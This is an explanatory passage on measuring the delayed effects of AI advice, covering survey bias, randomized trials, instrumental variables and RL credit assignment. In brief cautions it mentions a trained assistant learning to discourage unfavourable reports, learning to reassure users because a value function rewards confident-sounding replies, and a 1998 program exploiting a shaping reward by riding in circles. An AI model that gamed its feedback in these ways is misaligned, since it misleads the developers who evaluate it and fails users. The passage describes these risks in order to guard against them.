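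People also tend to remember the option they picked as better than it was and the one they rejected as worse, which is called choice-supportive memory. A user who left a job may remember the old office as gloomier than they found it at the time, and so report less regret. Over a long delay, a user's standards can also shift. Before the move, "reasonable hours" might have meant leaving at five. After two months among colleagues who stay until eight, it might mean leaving at seven, and the user would report that the hours are fine. Asking users in week 0 and again in week 8 how many hours they work avoids this problem.

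If users write down a forecast in week 0, they don't have to remember later what they expected. The developer can compare the result with the original 60% or 85%, instead of with a remembered figure that has drifted towards the result. Seeing their own forecasts may also help users, since Meyvis and colleagues found that people learned more from experience when they saw what they had predicted. Changing the order of the questions seems to help less. McCain's supporters misremembered their predictions about as badly whether they first reported their current feelings or first recalled the prediction.

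A recorded forecast can't correct for luck, stop users from blaming the adviser for a bad result, or account for people who never reply.

### Who replies

Suppose 1,000 users receive the follow-up and half are satisfied. If 30% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users reply, the developer gets 150 favourable reports and 50 unfavourable ones. That makes 75% of the replies favourable, even though only half of the users are satisfied.

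If the developer knew both response rates, the correction would be simple. Each reply stands for as many users as it takes, on average, to get one reply of that kind, so its weight is 1 divided by the response rate:

- 150 favourable replies × 1/0.30 = 500 content users
- 50 unfavourable replies × 1/0.10 = 500 discontented users

The weighted share is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, as it should be. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The same result has a compact form in terms of odds, the number of content users for each discontented one:

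odds among replies = true odds × (response rate of the content ÷ response rate of the discontented)

Here, favourable and unfavourable outcomes are equally common, but users with favourable outcomes are three times as likely to reply, so the developer sees three favourable replies for every unfavourable one.

The developer usually doesn't know these rates. Calculating the response rate of discontented users requires knowing how many there are, which is what the survey was supposed to find out. The 200 replies are consistent with anywhere from 15% of all users being content, if all 800 silent users are discontented, to 95%, if all of them are content. Surveying more people doesn't narrow this range, because a survey of a million users with the same response rates would also show 75%.

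Developers can estimate response rates for groups they can observe, such as users who gave the advice a thumbs up. If these users reply more often, developers can give each of their replies less weight. This removes the bias only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to reply. For example, if two users initially gave a thumbs up to advice about a new job, the one who now hates the job may still be the one who ignores the message.

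The bias can reverse the ranking of the two styles if it affects them unequally. If 30% of satisfied users and 10% of discontented users reply for both styles, 75% of style A's replies and 79% of style B's are favourable. Both figures are far too high, but style B correctly ranks higher. If only 7% of style A's discontented users reply, style A's figure rises to 81% and it overtakes style B. A model trained on the replies could cause such a difference in response rates by learning to discourage bad reports.

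A more reliable remedy is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not reply. In the example, 350 of the 800 silent users are content. The developer picks 80 of the 800 at random and offers them enough money that all of them answer. On average, 35 will be content, which scales up to 350 of the 800. Adding the 150 original favourable replies gives 500 out of 1,000, the correct 50%, and the developer doesn't need to know either response rate. In practice some of the 80 will refuse, but their refusals leave far less room for error than 800 missing replies.

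Payment helps. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and £18 an hour for the follow-up, and about 95% of them returned. If 950 out of 1,000 people answer, the missing 50 can change the share of all 1,000 who report a given outcome by at most five percentage points. But these participants had signed up for a study through a recruitment platform, and ordinary users of an assistant might be less likely to answer.

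Levitt also let participants name a friend or relative who could report on them, and about 30% did. Of these participants, 77% completed at least one survey themselves, and counting the reports from friends and relatives raised the share with at least one follow-up to 84%. Such reports can also be used to check the user's own account, but an assistant would need consent from both the user and the friend or relative.

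### Follow-ups inside the assistant

ChatGPT and Claude can both remember details from earlier conversations, so the easiest way to follow up is to ask the next time the user opens a chat. An assistant could ask how a job decision turned out when the user returns for help with a recipe. Users may also mention the outcome unprompted. Both methods miss everyone who has stopped using the assistant, and some of them may have stopped because of the advice.

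*Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how unhelpful answers affect people's return to a smartphone assistant. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, took one request from each of about 14,000 users, and human reviewers judged about 80% of the responses helpful. The team then weighted the data so that users with helpful and unhelpful responses were alike in characteristics such as device, type of request and earlier activity. An unhelpful response made people less likely to return. The difference was largest after about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant after about a week.

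Xiu and colleagues also worked out how this could distort a survey of active users. If 60% of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 points less likely to return, 68% of the users surveyed will be satisfied. But the largest effect they measured was only 3.2 points. With that figure, their formula gives just under 61%, so one bad answer about the weather should hardly affect a survey.

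Career advice may be different. A user who is happy in the new job has no reason to bring it up again, while one who is miserable might come back for help with a resignation letter. The users who return would then be less content than the rest, and surveying them would make the advice look worse than it was.

The study also found that new users who soon gave up had worded their requests in less typical ways than those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to respond unhelpfully to very unusual requests as to typical ones. Active users are therefore a poor sample of both people and questions, because those with the hardest questions may already have left. Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from as complete a list of users as possible and covering different kinds of requests and both frequent and occasional users. The career adviser's developer could draw the sample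 in week 0 from everyone who asks about a job, including people with unusual contracts or hardly any savings, and email them in week 8 even if they have not opened the assistant since.

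## Estimating what the advice caused

A user who is content in week 8 may still have received bad advice. The new manager may be kind, or the user may have done the opposite of what the assistant suggested. A high average can also be misleading. If 90% of users who ask about a promotion are content afterwards, but 95% would have been content with a different answer, the advice did harm.

The effect of advice is the difference between what happens after this answer and what would have happened after another one. Let Y(B) be a user's outcome in week 8 after an answer in style B, and Y(A) the same user's outcome after style A, with 1 for content and 0 for not content:

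effect on this user = Y(B) − Y(A)

The effect of using style B instead of style A is 1 if the user would be content only after B, −1 if they would be content only after A, and 0 if the style makes no difference. Each user gets only one of the two answers, so the developer never learns whether they would have been content after the other and can't calculate the effect on any particular person.

The average effect is easier to find. In the career example it is 56% − 50% = 6 percentage points, which equals the share of users whom style B helps minus the share whom it harms. The two shares remain unknown. Style B might help 6% of users and harm nobody, or help 50% and harm 44%.

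The effect of advice also depends on what it is compared with. An answer can be better than no advice but worse than what the previous model would have said. For a developer deciding whether to replace a model, the obvious comparison is with the model people use now.

### Assigning answers at random

The simplest way to estimate the average effect is to let a random number decide which style each user gets. The number has nothing to do with anyone's savings, temperament or employer, so the two groups contain roughly the same mix of people. Group A's average outcome then shows what would have happened, on average, to group B under style A, and the estimate is a subtraction:

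average effect ≈ (average outcome of users assigned to B) − (average outcome of users assigned to A)

Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. The same method can compare two versions of a model, as in OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o, though those tests measured what users liked at the time.

It is usually better to assign each user to one style of advice than to assign each conversation separately. Otherwise, someone who asks about the job offer on Monday and again on Thursday might get both styles, and nobody could tell which one led to the resignation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of AI assistance in 16 clinics in Kenya that randomised the 103 clinicians rather than the 9,691 patients. A clinician who learns something from the AI while treating one patient will still know it when treating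 the next. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference.

Users can also affect one another. If style B teaches people to negotiate harder for jobs that style A's users also want, part of style B's lead comes at the expense of style A's users and would vanish once everyone got style B. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, which tested an algorithm that recommends where in Switzerland refugees should live. One group got the algorithm's recommendations and the other got recommendations that imitated the existing procedure. Each group had its own quota of places in every canton, so the two never competed for the same place.

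### What goes wrong with ordinary logs

Developers already have huge logs of conversations, but comparing the outcomes of users who got different answers can mislead, because those users may also differ in their circumstances. Suppose half of the career adviser's users have ample savings and half have very little. The assistant tends to ask about savings when someone mentions money worries, so it gives style B to 80% of users with little savings and 20% of those with ample savings.

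| | Share who get style B | Content after style A | Content after style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample savings | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Little savings | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Everyone in the log | 50% | 62% | 44% |

Style B is six points better for both kinds of user, but it looks 18 points worse in the log as a whole because most of the users who received it were already in trouble. A developer who trained on this log would teach the assistant to reassure people. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when something affects both the advice people get and how things turn out for them.

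If the developer knows how likely each user was to get each style, inverse-probability weighting can correct the comparison, as it did for missing replies. A report from a style B user with ample savings counts for 1/0.2 = 5 users, and one from a style B user with little savings counts for 1/0.8 = 1.25. Of 1,000 users, 76 with ample savings and 144 with little are content after style B, so the weighted total is 76 × 5 + 144 × 1.25 = 560, which gives the correct 56%.

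The developer has a better chance of learning these probabilities for an AI adviser than for a human one. A human careers adviser may react to something unrecorded, such as a client's tired face. An assistant's answer depends only on the text it receives, including any stored memories, and on chance. The developer can run the same model on the same text a hundred times and count how often it answers in each style.

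Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied whether advice from an AI adviser influenced what small-business owners in Kenya did. When a word appeared in the advice, it was 4.2 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's later description of changes to the business. But an owner who asks about chickens will get advice about chickens and would probably write about them anyway. When the researchers accounted for the words in the owners' questions, the difference fell to 2.8 points, so about a third of the apparent influence had come from the questions.

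If the assistant always answers a certain kind of question in style B, this approach doesn't work for that kind of question, because the log has no users who asked it and got a different style. In a long conversation, the assistant's earlier messages influence the user's later ones, so adjusting for those later messages can remove some of the effect the developer wants to measure. The approach also doesn't help estimate the effects of things users choose for themselves, such as how often they talk to the assistant.

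*Living with AI Companions (2026)* is an example of that last problem. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. However, someone who is already losing friends may turn to a chatbot more often, and the same pattern would then appear even if the chatbot did no harm. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but that correction doesn't account for why some users relied on their companions more than others. A year of follow-up is valuable, but without random assignment it provides weaker evidence about causes than a shorter randomized trial would.

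### Being advised and following the advice

Random assignment determines which advice users get, but users decide what to do with it. The six-point gap in the career example is what we would see if everyone acted on the answer. Suppose instead that 60% of style B's users check their savings and contract, none of style A's users do, and style B changes nothing for people who don't check. The gap between the groups is then 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, and 53.6% of style B's users are content.

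The 3.6 points are the effect of being advised, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. The six points are the effect of following the advice. Comparing people who checked with people who didn't won't give the second number, since they differ in other ways too, but random assignment offers another route:

effect of following = (difference in outcomes between the groups) ÷ (difference in following between the groups)

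Here that is 3.6 ÷ 0.6 = 6. If 10% of style A's users had checked their savings without any prompting, the difference in following would be 0.5, and the same 3.6 points would imply an effect of 7.2. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the random assignment as the instrument. It requires four things:

- Chance alone must decide who gets which style.
- The style must change how many people take the action. If the difference is small, dividing by it magnifies every error.
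- The style must affect the outcome only through that action. This fails if style B's questions also make people so anxious that they sleep badly, or prompt them to call a friend who gives better advice.
- Nobody may do the opposite of what they would otherwise have done out of defiance, for example by refusing to check their savings only because the assistant brought them up.

Even then, the result applies only to people who check their savings because of the advice, not to those who would have checked anyway or those who wouldn't check even when advised to.

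The refugee trial meets these conditions unusually well. Placement officers made the final decision, but receiving the algorithm's recommendation raised a refugee's chance of going to the canton it had picked by about 88 percentage points. Over the first three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of months, and those in the algorithm group worked in 2.19 percentage points more. Dividing 2.19 by 0.88 gives an estimated effect of 2.49 points for refugees who went to the recommended canton because of the recommendation. Neither officers nor refugees knew which kind of recommendation they had, so the recommendation could hardly have affected employment except through where refugees lived. A chatbot's users, by contrast, read the advice themselves, and it can affect them in many ways besides the one action the developer has in mind.

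The calculation can also be applied to a French trial with far lower take-up, reported in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022). The public employment agency invited a random 56% of 212,277 job seekers to try Bob Emploi, a website that gives personalised tips. About 27% of those invited did, compared with 0.2% of the others. After 18 months, the invitation had made no detectable difference to employment, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share who had found any work. Dividing by 0.27 raises that limit to about 1.5 points for people who tried the website because they were invited.

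But the invitation may have had other effects. The meetings where job seekers heard about Bob Emploi also covered the agency's other services, and invited people were 2.4 percentage points more likely to see a caseworker in the next six months. Ben Dhia and colleagues attribute the results mostly to the website because the invitation raised its use far more than the use of other online resources. That is reasonable, but if employment had risen, it would have been hard to tell how much of the increase was due to caseworkers.

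For decisions about release, the effect of being advised is more useful than the effect of following the advice. If style B's advice is excellent but so tedious that nobody follows it, users are no better off. The effect of following the advice helps the developer decide whether to change the advice or how the assistant presents it.

### How many users a test needs

The earlier figures of 290 ratings and 1,080 follow-up replies per style come from a standard formula. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of reports needed in each group is approximately

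n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the power). For contentment after eight weeks, this gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2464) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,080.

| Comparison | Reports per style | Conversations per style if one user in five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval, 80% against 70% | 290 | Not applicable, as ratings arrive at once |
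| Content after eight weeks, 56% against 50% | 1,080 | 5,400 |
| The same if 60% follow the advice, 53.6% against 50% | 3,020 | 15,100 |

The gap appears squared in the formula, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of reports needed. If imperfect adherence cuts the gap to 60% of its size, the required sample nearly triples.

Information from week 0 can reduce the number of reports needed. If a user's original forecast and circumstances predict the outcome with a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the random variation and lowers the number from 3,020 to about 2,270. Otis and colleagues surveyed business owners three times before giving anyone the AI adviser, partly to make this kind of adjustment possible.

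### Advice and hobby chats in the UK trial

The most direct evidence on AI advice about personal decisions comes from a study by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025 they randomly assigned 2,302 participants, who broadly matched the UK's adult population, to nine conditions for a conversation with GPT-4o.

Eight of the nine conditions offered personal advice, one for each combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. People in the ninth condition, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest. A separate model screened each reply for harmful advice, and GPT-4o rewrote the flagged ones. A later manual review judged 0.09% of all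 replies potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, and there was no sign that drop-out differed between conditions. In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% reported having followed the advice. Access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two choices made no clear difference. The change in combined well-being score since the start was 0.02 lower for people who had received personal advice than for the hobby group (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). A lasting benefit of more than 0.04 over hobby chat is therefore unlikely. The gap between people who said they had followed the advice and people who said they hadn't was much larger, at 0.11.

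In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some probably had, because the model also made suggestions about hobbies, about 0.4 per exchange. Others may have said yes to please the researchers, or because the chatbot had suggested something they were going to do anyway. Whatever the mix of reasons, 75.6% can't be the share of people whose behaviour the advice changed.

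The 16-point difference isn't that share either, because the two groups were reporting on different kinds of action, and trying a new recipe takes less courage than confronting a manager. Follow-up questions about specific steps avoid this problem. If 60% of style B's users have checked their notice period, and 25% of style A's users have done so without the assistant mentioning it, style B led an extra 35% of its users to check.

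For the same reason, the trial can't provide a good instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of following advice. The control group was following other advice, and talking about a personal problem affected people's mood directly. Dividing by 0.16 would also make the uncertainty about six times as large.

The trial is strong evidence that one conversation with this model did little more for general well-being than a chat about hobbies. It had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also didn't measure whether people made better decisions. For example, a warning about a bad contract could save someone months of trouble without making them happier three weeks later.

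The similar rates of worsening depression and anxiety are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because the hobby group had only about 250 people. With groups of these sizes, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to about 12%, and could easily have missed a rise to 9%.

### When the same advice helps some people and harms others

The Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues measured something closer to the purpose of the advice. In 2023 they gave a random half of 640 small business owners a WhatsApp adviser, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got written business guides, so that both groups received some help and would be less inclined to exaggerate their results to please the researchers. Earlier studies had found that such guides rarely make a difference, and only one owner mentioned them when describing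 changes to their business.

The outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenues and profits. The researchers surveyed owners four times in the two months after the adviser became available, and 97% completed every survey. This figure is high partly because the trial admitted only people who had already completed three surveys, so the trial may not represent less patient users.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But the researchers had also planned in advance to compare businesses that were doing well before the trial with those that weren't. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made low performers do nearly 10% worse and may have made high performers do over 15% better. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing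 several effects at once, the p-value was 0.02 for low performers and 0.09 for high performers, against the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar suggestions. A program could not predict better than chance, from either the questions or the answers, whether a business was a high or low performer. The groups differed in what they did with the suggestions. Among low performers, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. High performers made more unusual changes. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

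The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the split itself. But it suggests that grading the text of the advice would not have revealed the problem, because a discount can help one shop and ruin another. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to make use of AI advice, and that human coaches might help those who lack it. An assistant could also ask about profit margins before suggesting a discount, as style B asks about savings, but the trial didn't test this.

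A French experiment addressed the same issue by giving different people different advice. Most online job-search tools encourage people to look at more occupations, but *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases (2026)* identifies a large group of job seekers who are pessimistic, search too little and aim too low. Messages designed to motivate this group increased their effort, raised the lowest wage they would accept and improved their chances of finding work.

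To detect a six-point difference between the effects on two equally large groups of users, the developer needs about four times as many reports as to detect an average effect of six points. A test can therefore show no average harm but be too small to reveal whether a third of users are worse off.

### Effects that take months or years

The UK or Kenyan researchers might have found something different if they had continued for another year. In the refugee trial, the employment rates of the two groups stayed close together for the first year, so a developer who checked after eight weeks would have seen no effect. After three years, the share of cases in which at least one adult had a job was 5.2 percentage points higher with the algorithm's recommendations than the control group's 47.7%.

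The 95% interval for this result is 1.1 to 9.2 points, and the researchers had not specified this measure in advance. Their planned measure was the share of months worked, which increased by 2.2 points and only just reached significance. Still, finding a job in a new country takes time, so a delayed effect is plausible.

Trials of advice to unemployed people have also followed participants long enough to find gains, though the advice came from simpler systems than today's chatbots. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* reports on people searching in occupations with few vacancies. Among unemployed people whose occupations had poor long-term prospects, those who received suggestions of suitable alternatives had 5–6% higher employment, hours and income after 18 months. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*,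 added automatic suggestions to a job-search website and found that more of the long-term unemployed got stable jobs.

Bob Emploi also suggested occupations and gave general coaching, but people had to visit a separate website that listed no jobs. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the study, concludes that coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations. Perhaps advice works better when users can act on it immediately, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

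A trial now under way in Kenya should give a clearer answer for conversational AI. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) is comparing an AI careers adviser, human mentors, a combination of the two and no guidance among about 4,000 young job seekers. Everyone who gets AI guidance receives the same kind of recommendation, and half of them then have a conversation that helps them plan and encourages them to act. This separates the effect of the recommendation's quality from the effect of the push to follow it.

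Baier will measure participants' employment, earnings and how well their jobs match what they want after six to nine months. It will judge the match by what they said they wanted before they received any guidance, so the adviser can't score well by changing their preferences. The plan also separates informing people from merely persuading them. Persuasion would show up as more action at first, followed by more regret and less persistence. The trial runs until July 2027.

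### A test before release

Suppose the career adviser's developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it gives better advice than the current one. Before the general release, the developer randomly assigns consenting users to the new model or the current one. Users should not know which version they have, and both models should stay unchanged until the last report is in. The main comparison includes all users in their assigned groups, whether or not they followed the advice.

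The developer should write down the main outcome, the follow-up date and the user groups to compare before seeing any results, because choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to mistake chance for an improvement. If a new model makes no difference and the developer checks 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The plan should also state how much worse the new model may be on the main outcome before the developer rejects it, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good.

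*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports a 12-month trial in which Mathioudakis and colleagues compared an AI-led diabetes prevention programme with human coaching. About 12.5% of people in each group met a combined goal for weight loss and exercise, and the results made it unlikely that the AI was more than 5.5 percentage points worse. More people completed the AI programme (64% against 50%), but this didn't lead to more of them reaching the goal. A developer who had chosen completion as the main outcome would have concluded that the AI programme was better.

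The developer should count serious harms separately, since a higher average can hide them. For the career adviser, one such harm might be a user resigning without another job and being unable to pay the rent. Someone who doesn't know which model the user had should review each case, as independent reviewers did with adverse events in the Kenyan clinics. Detecting a doubling in such harm takes about 2,300 reports per model if it affects 1% of the old model's users, and about 23,500 if it affects 0.1%. Follow-up surveys will therefore miss many rare harms, so the developer also needs to read conversations and investigate complaints.

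These studies have to finish while their results are still useful. The UK researchers tested a version of GPT-4o that was 14 months old. The Swiss authorities kept the matching method unchanged throughout their trial, even as better methods appeared. The trial's results came out more than six years after the first placements.

The career adviser's developer can work out in advance whether there is enough time to test a new model. Suppose 2,000 users a day ask about job offers, and the developer gives the new model to only 10% of them in case it is harmful. With nine times as many people on the old model, detecting a 3.6-point gap takes about 1,680 reports from the new model's users. If one in five replies, recruiting enough users takes six weeks, and the results arrive about 14 weeks after the start. If the developer pays users enough for 95% to reply, as in the UK trial, recruitment takes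 nine days and the results arrive in under ten weeks.

If the company replaces its models faster than that, the developer can test a feature that will carry over to the next model, such as the instruction to ask about savings before discussing a resignation. The result will still be useful when the model changes, but the developer should repeat the test occasionally because a new model may follow the same instruction differently.

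## Assigning a late reward to earlier turns

Random assignment can show which style of conversation works better, but not which turn made the difference. Suppose an assistant using style B asks about the user's savings, then about the new contract, and finally sums up what the user has said. If the user is content in week 8, the question about the contract may deserve most of the credit, or the user might have read the contract without being asked about it. Reinforcement learning has several methods for dividing a late reward among earlier turns, which differ in how noisy they are, how they go wrong and what the developer has to know beforehand.

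### How discounting shrinks a late reward

With a discount factor of γ, a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value. If each day is one step, the reply in week 8 is 56 steps away. A factor of 0.99 leaves 57% of the reward's value, and a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.3%.

Discounting can reverse a ranking. Suppose the developer counts approval on the first day once and contentment in week 8 twice. Style A leads by 0.10 on approval and style B leads by 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 on contentment, so style B ranks first. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, style B's lead on contentment shrinks to about 0.07 and style A ranks first. With a factor of 0.9, contentment in week 8 hardly counts.

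The effect of discounting depends on what counts as a step. If the developer counts turns instead of days and treats the outcome as the step after the third turn, a discount factor of 0.9 still leaves 73% of the reward for the first turn. Developers can also set γ to 1, as in the RUDDER and hindsight credit experiments below, so that a result counts fully however late it arrives.

### Crediting every turn with the final result

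The simplest method gives every turn the final result as its reward. Researchers call this Monte Carlo credit, because it averages over sampled results instead of predicting them. A popular version for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the developer compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage of an attempt = (its result − average result) ÷ standard deviation of the results

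Every word the model wrote during the attempt gets this same number. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, an error and the later repair of that error therefore receive equal credit. If all attempts end the same way, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same task, but each career user asks only once, so the developer would have to compare each user with other people in similar situations.

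In the career example, if the average contentment of 0.53 is the comparison, all three turns get +0.47 when the user ends up content and −0.53 when not. If the new firm loses its largest client in week 6 and the user ends up discontented, the model learns to ask less about savings. The effects of such accidents cancel out over many users, so the method has no systematic error, or bias. But it is noisy, because each turn's score depends on all the chance events of the following eight weeks. Zhang describes one study in which agents that received only a final reward ended up repeating the same safe actions.

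### Predicting the result from half a conversation

To reduce the noise, a developer can train a value function, a model that predicts the final result from the conversation so far. Each turn then earns the change in the prediction, which researchers call the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is any reward that arrives during the turn itself, which is zero until the user replies in week 8. With γ = 1, one invented conversation might look like this:

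| Moment | Predicted chance of contentment | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the offer | 53% | |
| The assistant asks about savings, which would last six months | 57% | +4 points |
| The assistant asks about the contract, and the user finds a clause to negotiate | 62% | +5 points |
| The assistant sums up | 62% | 0 |
| Week 8: the firm has lost its client and the user is discontented | 0% | −62 points |

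The credits add up to −53 points, the same amount that Monte Carlo credit would have given each of the three turns. The loss is now correctly assigned to the weeks after the conversation.

Some of the four points credited to the savings question reflect what the answer revealed about the user, rather than how much the question helped. If the user had said the savings would last only three weeks, the prediction would have fallen, and the question would have lost credit for revealing bad news. With an accurate value function, good and bad news cancel out over many users, leaving only the effect of asking.

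An inaccurate value function is more dangerous. Suppose it predicts overly good outcomes for users who sound confident. Reassurance makes users write more confidently, which raises the prediction, so the assistant learns to reassure. Averaging over more conversations doesn't remove this error, because it occurs in all of them.

Generalised advantage estimation lets developers choose a point between the two methods:

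advantage of turn t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the savings question gets only its own +4 points. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the later predictions cancel out and the question gets −53, as with Monte Carlo credit. Values in between add some bias but reduce noise.

Both methods are harder to use in long conversations. *MICA* (2026), a paper on training for emotional support, avoids value functions because their errors can accumulate over many turns. It also avoids comparing different replies from the same point, because the number of branches would grow exponentially. Instead, it combines an immediate reward for each turn with the sum of the rewards that follow. This works only if someone or something can score each turn, which is difficult with career advice.

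### Moving the reward to the steps that caused it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that delay makes both bias and variance worse. If a learner passes the reward back one step at a time, the number of updates it needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay. With Monte Carlo credit, the number of estimates that a late reward makes noisier can also grow exponentially.

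Their method, also called RUDDER, breaks up the final reward and hands it out earlier:

1. Collect complete episodes with known results.
2. Train a network to read each episode step by step and predict the final result at every step.
3. Reward each step with the change from the previous prediction.
4. Pay any gap between the last prediction and the true result as an extra reward at the end.

The table above follows the same pattern. The extra reward keeps each episode's total unchanged, so the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the old ones, even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions are perfect, each step's reward equals its full expected contribution, and the learner only has to average immediate rewards. RUDDER's network also learns directly from finished episodes, while an ordinary value function often learns from its own later predictions.

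In the Atari game Bowling, where the reward arrives at the end of the episode, RUDDER reassigned it to the movements that steered the ball into the pins. Across 52 Atari games, the same algorithm learned faster with RUDDER than without it in 32 and reached higher final scores in 29. The overall advantage was slight, but the gains were considerable in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose for their delayed rewards. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, that its network handles very long sequences poorly, and that wrong predictions can produce distracting rewards.

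For the career adviser, RUDDER would need many conversations with reported outcomes. In most cases, it would also leave nearly all of the reward at the final step. Knowing which style a user got moves the best prediction only from 53% to 50% or 56%, and no network can predict from today's conversation that a user will lose a client next month.

### Adding bonuses without changing the goal

Developers sometimes add rewards along the way to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a program from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its developers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

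The arithmetic is simple. If each move costs 1 point and each move forward earns a bonus of 3, going forward and back again yields 2 − 1 = +1 point, and the program can repeat this forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent it. The developer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, and pays only for changes in it:

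F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If moving forward raises the potential by 3, moving back lowers it by 3. The round trip now yields 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as without the bonus.

Over a whole episode, everything in between cancels out. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(starting state), whatever the learner does. Shaping therefore lowers the expected return of every action in a state by the same amount:

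Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The advantage, Q − V, stays the same. The best policies remain the best, and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to keep the best policies the best.

If the career adviser's developer gives a reward of 0.05 for every question about money or contracts, the assistant could keep asking such questions until the user gives up. The developer could instead assign a potential of 0.05 to each relevant fact that the conversation has established, and give a bonus when the total potential rises. Asking about savings twice then adds no extra reward, and the developer subtracts all the bonuses at the end. The bonuses still help because they give the model hints long before week 8. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization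 are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates.

The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Shaping also preserves the faults of the original goal, so if contentment in week 8 is a poor target, the assistant will only learn to pursue it sooner.

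### Working backwards from the outcome

Value functions and RUDDER move forward through the conversation and ask how each turn changes the expected result. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and ask how likely each earlier action is, given what happened. They write h(a|x,z) for the probability that the model chose response a in situation x, given that the return turned out to be z. The advantage is then

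Adv(x,a) = average of [1 − π(a|x) ÷ h(a|x,z)] × z, over the conversations with response a

If the outcome is equally common after this response and after others, h equals π, so the bracket is zero and the response gets no credit. If the response made the outcome more likely, h is larger than π and the credit is positive.

In the career example, the assistant uses each style half the time. Of 1,000 users, 500 get style B and 280 of them are content, while 250 of the 500 who get style A are. Style B therefore accounts for 280 of 530 good outcomes, or 52.8%. A discontented user has z = 0 and adds nothing, so style B's advantage is

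0.56 × (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.528) = 0.03

This equals 0.56 − 0.53, the advantage from the original definition. For style A, h is 47.2% and the same calculation gives −0.03.

The average credit is the same as with Monte Carlo, but the credit for single conversations varies far less. When a style B user is content, the response gets about 0.05 instead of +0.47, because most such users would have been content anyway.

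However, the developer needs data to estimate h. If that data comes from the same 1,000 users, the result is exactly style B's observed average minus the overall average, with all its original uncertainty. Hindsight saves data only if a model can learn h from many situations and apply it to new ones.

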